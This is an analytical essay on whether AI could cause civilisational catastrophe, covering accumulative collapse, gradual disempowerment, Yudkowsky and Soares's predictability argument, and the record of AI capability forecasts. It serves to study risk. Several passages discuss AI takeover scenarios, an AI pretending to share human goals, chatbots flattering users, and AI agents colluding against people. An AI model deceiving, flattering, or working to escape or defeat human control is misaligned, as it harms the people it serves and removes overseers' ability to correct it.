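Correlation can also make AI safer. If engineers find a flaw in one copy of a model, they can correct every copy at once, whereas nobody can correct a bad habit in every banker at once. But this only helps if they find the flaw in time and still control the copies.

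### Recovery

After Setzer's death, the people and institutions that might respond to it could still do so. His mother could hire lawyers, and journalists could report what had happened. Public officials have since become involved in similar cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight US state attorneys general announced against the company on one day in October. Many of the claims resemble ones against Meta that the states had recently settled, so officials were already applying what they had learned from social media to chatbots.

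The same event that does the damage can also disable the people and institutions that would normally repair it. Engineers from a neighbouring city can help when one city loses power, but in a blackout across a whole continent they have no electricity at home either, and they may not be able to buy fuel or telephone each other.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected than any earlier one, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly trouble in one region can disrupt the rest. This is good evidence that harm spreads faster than it used to, but it doesn't show that recovery has become harder. The connections that spread the virus also let countries share its genetic sequence within weeks and ship vaccines around the world within about a year. Whether connections help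 or hurt after a disaster depends on which of them still work.

### No second try

Ng's comparison with aeroplanes assumes that engineers can learn from a crash. To see how much this matters, suppose a new technology has ten dangerous faults, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster before anybody fixes it. If society can recover from disasters, we should expect about one, after which engineers would know more than they did before. If any one of these disasters would be the end of civilisation, the chance of getting through all ten faults is

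0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

Small failures can greatly improve those odds if they reveal the faults first. If they let engineers cut the risk from each fault to 1 per cent, the chance of getting through all ten rises to 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. So sceptics can accept that nobody learns from their own extinction and still reasonably expect us to avoid it, as long as smaller failures give enough warning.

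### Catastrophes that accumulate

Each example of a common cause so far has involved a moment when things go wrong. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe "decisive" if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In what she calls an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but together they may change the climate irreversibly.

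A decisive catastrophe starts with one AI system and quickly spreads almost everywhere. An accumulative one starts with many systems, none of which threatens humanity by itself. These systems damage different parts of society, and the resulting problems make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news may refuse to believe what officials tell them during a blackout.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

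If she is right, it is a mistake to treat harm to people and harm to humanity as separate, because many of the harms sceptics readily accept are the beginnings of the catastrophe she describes. But her story doesn't show that accumulated small harms would be enough to cause it. She argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, yet the disturbance in her story is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a terrible shock to *any* society. The story would be more convincing if something we routinely survive today, such as a bank failure or a bad storm, set off the collapse.

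She also answers the objection that nobody could predict how so many disruptions would interact. She sees the model's complexity as an advantage because it can help us decide what to monitor, including early signs that a society is becoming unstable. But she says that how to identify those signs is still an open question. Until someone answers it, we can use the model as a reason to watch for instability, but not to judge how much is dangerous.

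### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future without any triggering event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) first ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook, is that economies and governments depend on people's work. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because you have earned some money yourself. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century.

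Suppose AI systems can do more and more of this work better and more cheaply than people can. A company that replaces its staff gains an advantage, and its competitors have to follow or risk going out of business. Less money goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of that money persuading politicians and the public to let them replace more people. All of this can happen without an AI turning against us or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

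What Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment might at first look like success, because the economy grows quickly and people may even become richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

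A gradual loss of control is almost the opposite of the Setzer case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that it isn't the work of a single agent and doesn't lead to a single defining event. There is no transcript for a lawyer to read and no date for the disaster. A sensible manager or minister could defend each decision along the way. Someone who looks for a route to catastrophe by asking what terrible thing the AI would do could easily miss this one, because the AI might be doing its job well.

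Competition drives gradual disempowerment. It puts the same pressure on every company and country at once, so their decisions to replace people with AI are not independent.

Its steps are specific enough to question, and some look much stronger than others. Companies do replace workers to save money, but it is harder to see why voters would let this continue until they could no longer afford food. Kulveit and colleagues reply that by then companies would have used their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and that people might find it harder to organise against a state that uses AI to influence them. That could happen, but they give no evidence that resistance would fail.

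### Can societies adapt in time?

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who worries about the dangers of superintelligence, gave a talk about why experts disagree over them. The best sceptical reply, he thinks, is that dangerous technologies cause smaller problems first, and we respond with laws, police, inspections and treaties, as we did with the ozone hole and nuclear weapons. Asbestos and leaded petrol were harder to deal with, but Nielsen thinks that for each such failure there are thousands of innovations whose early problems our institutions largely overcame. Sceptics can add that people live all over the world, under many governments, so a mistake in one place need not ruin the rest.

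This is a reason to expect routes to fail even when nobody has described them. The strength of this reason depends on the kind of catastrophe.

Being spread out protects people best against dangers that have to reach them physically, and less against the failure of systems they share. A farmer in Kenya and a nurse in Norway live thousands of miles apart but may depend on the same satellites and cloud computing companies. If those fail, both could be in difficulty on the same day.

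Learning from small harms works best when they resemble the large one. Companies may learn a good deal from chatbot lawsuits about protecting vulnerable users, but very little about what happens when hundreds of agents act together. They can learn much more about that from the Hugging Face attack. Outside investigators published a report on it within about six weeks, which counts in the sceptics' favour.

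People can also learn the wrong lesson from a small crisis. After the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s, the United States more or less avoided a recession. Besley and Hennessy say this encouraged the belief that governments could let bubbles burst and deal with the consequences afterwards. So the small crisis made people less careful before the large one in 2008. But governments did rescue the banks that year, and the world economy recovered, as the resilience argument would predict.

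Nielsen himself replies that the argument assumes AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Chemists described the danger to the ozone layer in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. Thirteen years was fast enough because the damage built up slowly. AI systems became far more capable in the nearly two years between Setzer's death and the settlement. If a dangerous ability appeared and spread within a few months, courts and treaties would probably be too slow, though engineers might respond in time.

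As an example of a sudden change, Nielsen mentions Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was wrong, but governments then had time to adapt, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The example is better evidence for Nielsen's claim that technology can surprise experts than for the idea that institutions can't recover from the surprise.

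Speed is less of a problem for the sceptic if the catastrophe is gradual, because people would have years to notice that something was wrong. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues all describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back, so that in their accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people form movements, elect new governments and refuse to use technologies they dislike.

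That is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and stop the process. But he is right that opposition has little chance of success in either account, and anyone estimating the risk needs to know what that chance is.

But opposition doesn't always make a society safer. Jedlička points out that even a sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious upheaval before the technology does.

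The outcome may also depend on when people resist. Workers who strike while their employers still need them have a lot of power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about what keeps economies and governments serving human interests, workers who wait until AI can do their jobs will have much less.

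## Can the outcome be predicted when the route cannot?

Anyone who thinks that humans can't foresee a superintelligence's methods needs a reason to expect a catastrophe that doesn't depend on foreseeing them. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that we can sometimes know where a process will end without knowing the steps along the way. If this holds for AI, a warning of catastrophe doesn't have to explain how it would happen.

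### Kasparov and the airport

Yudkowsky made this argument in his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, now on the website Read the Sequences. He begins with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, because all he can do is look for the best move himself, and he isn't good enough to find it. He would do the same for an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G, so his guesses about the two men's moves are identical. He then asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is the better player.

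He answers that he expects the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won. This belief could be false, because it rules out a vast number of possible final positions, though it also allows a vast number. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G.

In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't tell which way the friend will go, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and made completely different turns.

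Suppose there are 12 junctions with three choices at each. That makes 3^12 = 531,441 possible sequences of turns, and the passenger has no idea which of them lead to the airport. He can still be 99 per cent sure of getting there, because

P(arrival) = the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end at the airport

One way to find this sum is to estimate every term and add the estimates, which is roughly what people attempt when they list routes to an AI catastrophe. The passenger instead estimates the total directly, from what he knows about the driver.

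Yudkowsky says the passenger can predict the outcome only if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him to the airport, and knows enough about the city. A kind and clever friend who arrived in the city yesterday might well get lost.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea in the introduction to their 2025 book, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but it's easy to predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, nobody knows which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. They call such predictions "easy calls" and say that good forecasting consists of finding them.

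They think it is very easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. The book's website repeats the chess comparison in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, using the chess program Stockfish. Its moves are hard to predict, but it is easy to predict that it will beat a human. On this view the story of Sable is only an illustration, and Quirk worries that readers who find fault with its details will think they have refuted the book.

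But the ice cube and Kasparov are predictable for different reasons. The ice melts because almost every possible arrangement of the molecules is a glass of water with no ice in it, not because anything in the glass is trying to melt it. A lottery player will almost certainly miss the jackpot for the same reason, since only one of the 45,057,474 ways to pick 6 numbers out of 59 wins it. In chess, though, most legal sequences of moves don't end in a win for Kasparov, and he wins because he picks the ones that do.

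The book's argument depends on both kinds of prediction. It has to show that a superintelligence would get its way in a conflict with us, which is like the prediction about Kasparov. It also has to show that we would die whatever the superintelligence wanted. That is more like the prediction about the ice cube, because the claim is that almost all goals lead to our deaths, though nobody has counted the goals.

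The prediction described as an "easy call" also varies. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) says it is that we would lose control of superhuman AI by default. Quirk searched the book for the phrase and lists several others, including that superintelligence could defeat humanity and that it will leave no survivors. Chess supports the claim that it *could* defeat us much better than the claim that no one would survive. One easy call on Quirk's list was wrong. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose airliner broke up in mid-air, would die, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope.

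### How much surprise proves

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy, who gave Axios the estimate of 99.99 per cent, tries to prove that a smarter agent's actions are unpredictable. He argues that if a person could accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes, she could make the same decisions herself, and so would be as intelligent as it is. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that nobody can predict all its decisions.

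Yampolskiy's argument rules out predicting every decision precisely, but leaves open how many we could predict. A weak chess player can often tell that Kasparov is about to recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that we may be able to foresee outcomes. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, didn't know which move it would make next, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, but the same is true of other things we engineer, such as bridges.

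If he is right, our inability to describe a superintelligence's exact plan is not evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, because an incompetent system's actions are also unpredictable.

Yudkowsky made this point himself with an imaginary chess opponent. For every position, Yudkowsky estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each move, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. Move by move, this opponent is exactly as hard for him to predict as Kasparov. He would beat it easily, because its surprising moves are mostly blunders, while Kasparov's have a purpose he has missed. So he needs to know that Kasparov is good before he can treat a surprising move as a bad sign for himself.

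Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes the related point that an AI system may baffle us because it looks for solutions where we don't, while being less competent than we are overall. People can misjudge how competent a baffling system is, even in a game. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote about its style after the second game, when it seemed to play positions that human experts considered evenly balanced and then win. It lost the fourth game after a run of moves that were simply bad. In a note to the reprint, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he says that this loss partly invalidated what he had written.

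### Does anyone know the goal?

We know what Kasparov is trying to do because the rules of chess define winning, but nobody knows what a superintelligence would be trying to do. If you get into a stranger's car and he is a competent driver, you can predict that he will reach his destination. To predict that you will be harmed, you would also need to know something about where strangers usually go.

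Soares supplied the missing premise on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He argues that an AI can probably get more of whatever it is pursuing if it has more sunlight and more computers. He concludes that an AI that doesn't care about people will take the resources they need, and that we will die as ants die under a skyscraper, without the builders hating them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this outcome overwhelmingly more likely than survival in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, though they add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty.

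The premise is plausible for a system that pursues a goal relentlessly and by any available means, but it is much less clear that AI will be like that. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a range of systems, from a thermostat, to a slightly better one that also controls the windows, to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Useful AI systems might stay well short of that extreme, handling situations by something like habit and never looking for strange new ways to achieve their goals. Grace thinks customers might prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unexpected ways.

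She also points out that the premise depends on long-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game she is playing has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for a better coach.

People train AIs, so an AI's goals won't be a random draw from all possible goals either. Grace compares this to image generators, which learned what faces look like so well that they hardly ever leave out the nose. She suggests that an AI that learned human values that accurately might differ from us no more than we differ from one another. But an AI could know what people value without caring about it. Soares says that chatbots can correctly explain how to treat a user who shows signs of psychosis, then do something else in a real conversation. Grace acknowledges that an AI might understand its situation and only pretend to share our goals, in which case its real goals could be almost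 anything.

Clara Collier worries about superintelligent AI but reads the behaviour of today's systems more hopefully. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book, Collier observes that developers train these systems on human writing, and that when the systems have acted against people's interests, their motives haven't looked alien. Chatbots, for example, flatter people because flattery keeps people using them. Soares would say that we can learn nothing from the systems' usual good behaviour, because an AI that cares about us and one that has merely learned to behave well in training would look the same for now. Similarly, an observer who saw early humans eating well and having children could have concluded that they cared about passing on their genes, but their descendants invented junk food and birth control.

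Soares is claiming that helpful behaviour leaves the odds unchanged. That is right only if training would produce the same behaviour whatever the AI cared about. His claim seems too strong, since some strange goals would surely show up earlier than others. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that evolution had no engineer who could stop it halfway, try awkward test cases and change course.

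We can write the whole prediction as

P(catastrophe) = P(the AI pursues a goal relentlessly) × P(the goal leaves no room for us, given that it does) × P(it gets its way, given both)

where every factor assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. The comparison with Kasparov bears only on the last one. A reader who finds it completely convincing and puts that factor at 99 per cent, but puts the other two at 50 per cent each, will arrive at about 25 per cent. Quirk is close to being such a reader. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat us and is less persuaded that it would choose to. He also thinks it hardly matters whether the probability is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, because all three are good reasons not to build one.

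### Is the AI able to win?

Chess players have ratings, and the ratings give odds. Under the standard formula, a player whose rating is D points above her opponent's should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. With a lead of 1,000 points she should score 99.7 per cent. That is why predicting Kasparov's victory over a club player is so safe. The ratings come from the results of a great many games, and nobody has a rating for superintelligence against humanity, because they have never played.

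Superintelligence is defined by ability at intellectual work, so the definition alone doesn't show that a superintelligence could win a conflict with people. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Even Stockfish can lose if it starts without its queen and most of its other pieces. In a conflict with AI, people would begin with the armies, the factories and the power stations, unless they had already handed them over to AI. Kraus lists ways to keep that advantage, such as tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheap AI systems that read everything a more powerful one writes.

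Chess also has only two players. Kraus says that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, many of which might not want a single agent to take over. Kraus adds that even imperfectly loyal agents might not collude against us on a large scale. Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether these agents would be on our side at all, and the chess analogy doesn't help answer that question.

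Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than people could win if there were enough of them, and that they might soon rival humanity in population and resources. This seems to me an ordinary kind of reasoning, like predicting that the larger army will win without knowing how the battle will go.

The argument requires an estimate of how many AI systems there would be, what they would control and whether they would act together. It therefore once again depends on describing a route, even though that route doesn't require a brilliant plan that nobody can foresee.

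### Does the AI know the terrain?

A chess player can see the whole board, and the rules never change. In the real world, much is hidden from everyone, and some of it cannot be worked out with any amount of intelligence.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this objection on chaos, the tendency of small uncertainties in some systems to grow exponentially. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days for this reason. Their clearest example is pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of

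5^12 ≈ 244 million

which turns an error the width of an atom into one of about 2 centimetres, roughly the size of a disk. Better measurement helps surprisingly little. Someone who measured the starting position a million times more precisely could predict only eight or nine more bounces, because 5^8.6 is about a million.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over a long period. They don't claim to have proven this, because nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects a person's behaviour.

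The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same argument would apply to people, who can't predict chaotic systems either but still carry out plans. People can often control a system they can't predict. For example, rapid vibration will hold even a chaotic double pendulum upright. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong similarly suggested that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

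I find no way around this reply for the general objection.

Chaos is a serious obstacle to someone who can't change her plan once it starts, but a much smaller one to someone who can adjust it as she goes. The driver on the way to the airport can't predict the traffic, but he can see a jam and take another road. A pinball player with flippers can catch the ball and aim again.

Delay may protect us better. Kraus doubts that a superintelligence could develop new weapons quickly, because it would need to run experiments, which take time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to rely on simulations, design technology with large margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. These methods could save it a lot of time, but nobody knows how much, and a delay protects people only if they notice the danger and use the time to respond.

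Some tasks also leave no room for superior skill. As Arbital notes, a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a human who knows the game. Taking control of a civilisation is more complicated than tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence would probably have some advantage. The comparison with chess assumes that this advantage would be as decisive as Stockfish's.

### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch rejects forecasts that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls them prophecy, and uses "prediction" for what follows from a good explanation we already have. The philosopher Karl Popper had given the reason: if we could say today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it.

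We have a good explanation of why Kasparov beats weaker players, and his victory doesn't depend on new science. But the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence would depend on what it discovered, and on what people and their own AI systems discovered in response. Whether famine came also depended on future discoveries, and Ehrlich's forecast failed because he left out what plant breeders were about to achieve.

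We can predict that somebody will create knowledge without knowing what it will be. A novelist who hasn't worked out her plot can still predict that she will finish her book, and a large drug company will probably discover more medicines than a small one. We can make these predictions because we know a lot about novelists and drug companies, and such predictions get worse as we know less about the process. Deutsch's objection is therefore strong against near-certainty about superintelligence, but weaker against the modest claim that a much better researcher would probably discover more than we do.

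If nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, that also counts against confidence in safety, because nobody can promise that the defenders will discover what they need in time.

Deutsch has a separate reason for doubting that AI would outclass us. He holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so an AI could surpass us only in speed and memory. But those advantages might be enough for it to outclass us. If two chess players understand the game equally well, but one has an hour for each move and the other has a second, we can easily predict who will win.

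### What better searchers have found

Until recently, nobody could test whether an AI system would find things that human experts had searched for and missed. Some evidence now exists, but it is mixed.

Anthropic reports that in 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in software that experts had been reviewing for decades. Anyone who had concluded from those reviews that the software had no such flaws would have been wrong. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look impressive, but other people can check a software flaw once someone points it out. We also can't tell from Anthropic's account how often AI systems miss flaws, because nobody knows how many are left.

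In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 mathematical problems that mathematicians had not solved. The model solved 2 of them within a fixed budget, a success rate of about 3%. It might solve more with a larger budget, as might a later model, but some of the problems may be beyond any method now known.

It would be a mistake to find 2 out of 68 reassuring without asking how many successes an attacker needs. If an AI had 68 independent ways to attempt something, each with a 2 in 68 chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

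1 − (66/68)^68 ≈ 87 per cent

This calculation assumes that there are ways to succeed and that a failed attempt doesn't make later ones harder. The second assumption holds when searching for a proof, but a failed attempt to seize a power grid would put people on their guard.

Neither case closely resembles a search for a route to catastrophe. A program can quickly test whether a suspected software flaw is real, and a mathematician can check a proof, but nobody can check a plan for defeating a civilisation without trying it. The evidence does show that two searchers may have very different probabilities of detecting the same thing, and the d in the (1 − d) rule is the detection probability of whoever did the searching.

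Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a route that people could find and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of a route that only a better searcher could find. The chance of at least one is then 19 per cent. If a good human search, with d = 0.9 for the first kind, finds nothing, the chance of a route that people could find drops to about 1.1 per cent. The chance of the other kind stays at 10 per cent because the search could not have found it. The total therefore falls by nearly half, to about 11 per cent.

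But the second 10 per cent needs a justification. Anyone who bases it on Yudkowsky's argument has to defend his conditions, especially the premise about goals. Someone who wants to lower it could ask a capable AI system to look for routes. If the system found none, that would be stronger evidence than another human's failure to find one, provided that the system searched as well as it could and reported honestly.

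## Does the unpredictability of AI capabilities make catastrophe less likely?

Someone who accepts that people have missed routes to catastrophe might still feel reassured because AI develops so unpredictably that any forecast about it, including one of catastrophe, is probably wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument in March 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied that it was an example of what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy. They disagree mostly about what follows from our uncertainty, but how uncertain we are also matters, because some things about AI are quite predictable.

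### What is predictable about AI

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and they call a measure of its errors the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) points out that loss falls very regularly as developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power together. Too little of any one of these limits the result. Developers can therefore estimate the loss a model will reach on a given budget before they spend any of it.

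Broad measures of ability have been fairly steady too. Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, its Capabilities Index, and says the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. But Epoch also found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A forecast that extended the old trend for two years past April 2024 would have been about 14 points too low, nearly a year's progress at the new rate.

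Particular abilities are much harder to foresee. In one of Ganguli and colleagues' examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. On a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25 per cent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent.

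A language model's ability to add can change suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly, because addition is a tiny part of what the model learns. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season on average.

They also point out that people may not know what an existing model can do, because nobody has asked it to do everything. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. So people can be ignorant of what a current model can already do, as well as what the next one will be able to do.

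### Sudden leaps or crude scores?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls these leaps "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones don't. Nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the leaps come from the way researchers keep score. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains, a model's chance of reasoning correctly may rise smoothly while a pass-or-fail mark stays near zero and then shoots up. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the examiner gives no credit unless all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability

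p^10

As the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the pass rate on a task with ten independent steps rises from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent to 35 per cent. Someone who saw only the pass rate would report a sudden new ability, even though marking each step would have shown steady improvement.

This suggests that better measurements would help forecasters by removing some of the surprises. It is less reassuring about dangerous abilities, because pass-or-fail scoring is often the right way to measure those. A hacker who gets nine steps out of ten right may still be locked out, so the people defending the system experience a sudden jump even if the hacker's skill grew smoothly.

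Researchers still disagree about how many of the leaps would disappear under a better measure. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some might be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the claimed abilities "evaporate" in Schaeffer and colleagues' results, and finds their test for counting an ability as emergent notably strict. An October 2026 chapter in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested.

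Schaeffer himself later worked on why particular abilities remain hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that researchers can predict a model's average score across many tests better than its score on any one of them, and that on many tasks the leaps remain even with smoother measures. Multiple-choice questions show one reason. Suppose a larger model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3. If the probability it gives one of the wrong answers has risen to 0.35, it will choose that one. To predict the score, we would need to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

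Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores improved predictably, along a simple curve, as the loss fell. This happened on 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

Only some of the 28 irregular tasks are therefore cases of an ability appearing suddenly. In many, a better model unexpectedly did no better. The results also depended heavily on the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. Lourie and colleagues used results from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may eventually make such predictions reliable.

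One response is to predict something less precise than the score a given model will get. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a boundary near the top of what models reach once developers have finished adapting them. This seems more useful for safety, because a dangerous ability matters even if only the best models have it. The paper also notes that adapting a model after its main training run can change its performance substantially without any more computing power in that run, so someone who tracks only the size of training runs will miss some of the changes in performance.

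### How the forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had forecasters predict the best AI scores on four tests by June 2022. Their median forecast for competition mathematics problems was 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading pictures, they predicted 70.4 per cent and the result was 66.6 per cent. He set the questions before anyone knew the answers, so these errors were not chosen for being memorable, but four tests is a very small sample.

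More recent forecasts of test scores have also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For example, the experts' forecasts were too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. On ARC Prize's standard testing software, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Epoch's index usually rises by only seven or eight points in six months. With software that used features designed by OpenAI, Astra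 scored 99.9 per cent on the same day as its standard result, so even the present ability of a known model depended on how people tested it.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

Expectations about AI in biology may also have exceeded the evidence. AI models do well on written biology tests, which led people to worry that they could teach beginners dangerous laboratory skills. In the summer of 2025, researchers tested this with 153 novices, who attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, and the difference could be due to chance. So few people finished in either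 group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested only the models available in mid-2025. It did show that a model can score well on written tests without helping novices much in the laboratory.

In these few examples, forecasters usually underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how quickly everything else would follow. If that pattern is general, it gives sceptics some comfort, because a catastrophe would depend on what AI does outside tests. But relying on the pattern would be rash, because Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated AI's score on a test, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about AI's effects on the world.

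### Cowen's argument

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting its effects in the medium or long term. He writes that when printing began, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. Printing helped to produce the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also religious wars and the writings of Lenin and Hitler.

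He concludes that we should respond to predictions of AI catastrophe with "radical agnosticism" rather than argue about their details. On this view, every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. Extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone might imagine, so we shouldn't be impressed that extinction is possible.

Cowen also explains why thoughtful people become pessimistic. It is easier to destroy than to create, so a story of destruction is easy to tell. A story in which millions of people and institutions adjust to AI and things turn out well is almost impossible to tell in detail. He argues that the longer people reason about a future they can't see, the more pessimistic they will get, whether or not the pessimism is warranted.

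He then considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option. If we will face radical uncertainty whatever we do, he argues, we should at least get the benefits of AI, which might include help against other threats to humanity, and get them before China does. He isn't against safety research, and has funded some of it himself.

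The explanation of pessimism fits Tversky and Koehler's finding that people's estimates of an outcome rise when they consider its causes separately. Someone who spends years listing ways that AI could kill everyone may well be inflating his own estimate this way. But if it really is easier to destroy than to create, then destruction is easier to cause as well as to imagine. For example, a fire can burn down in an hour a house that took a year to build.

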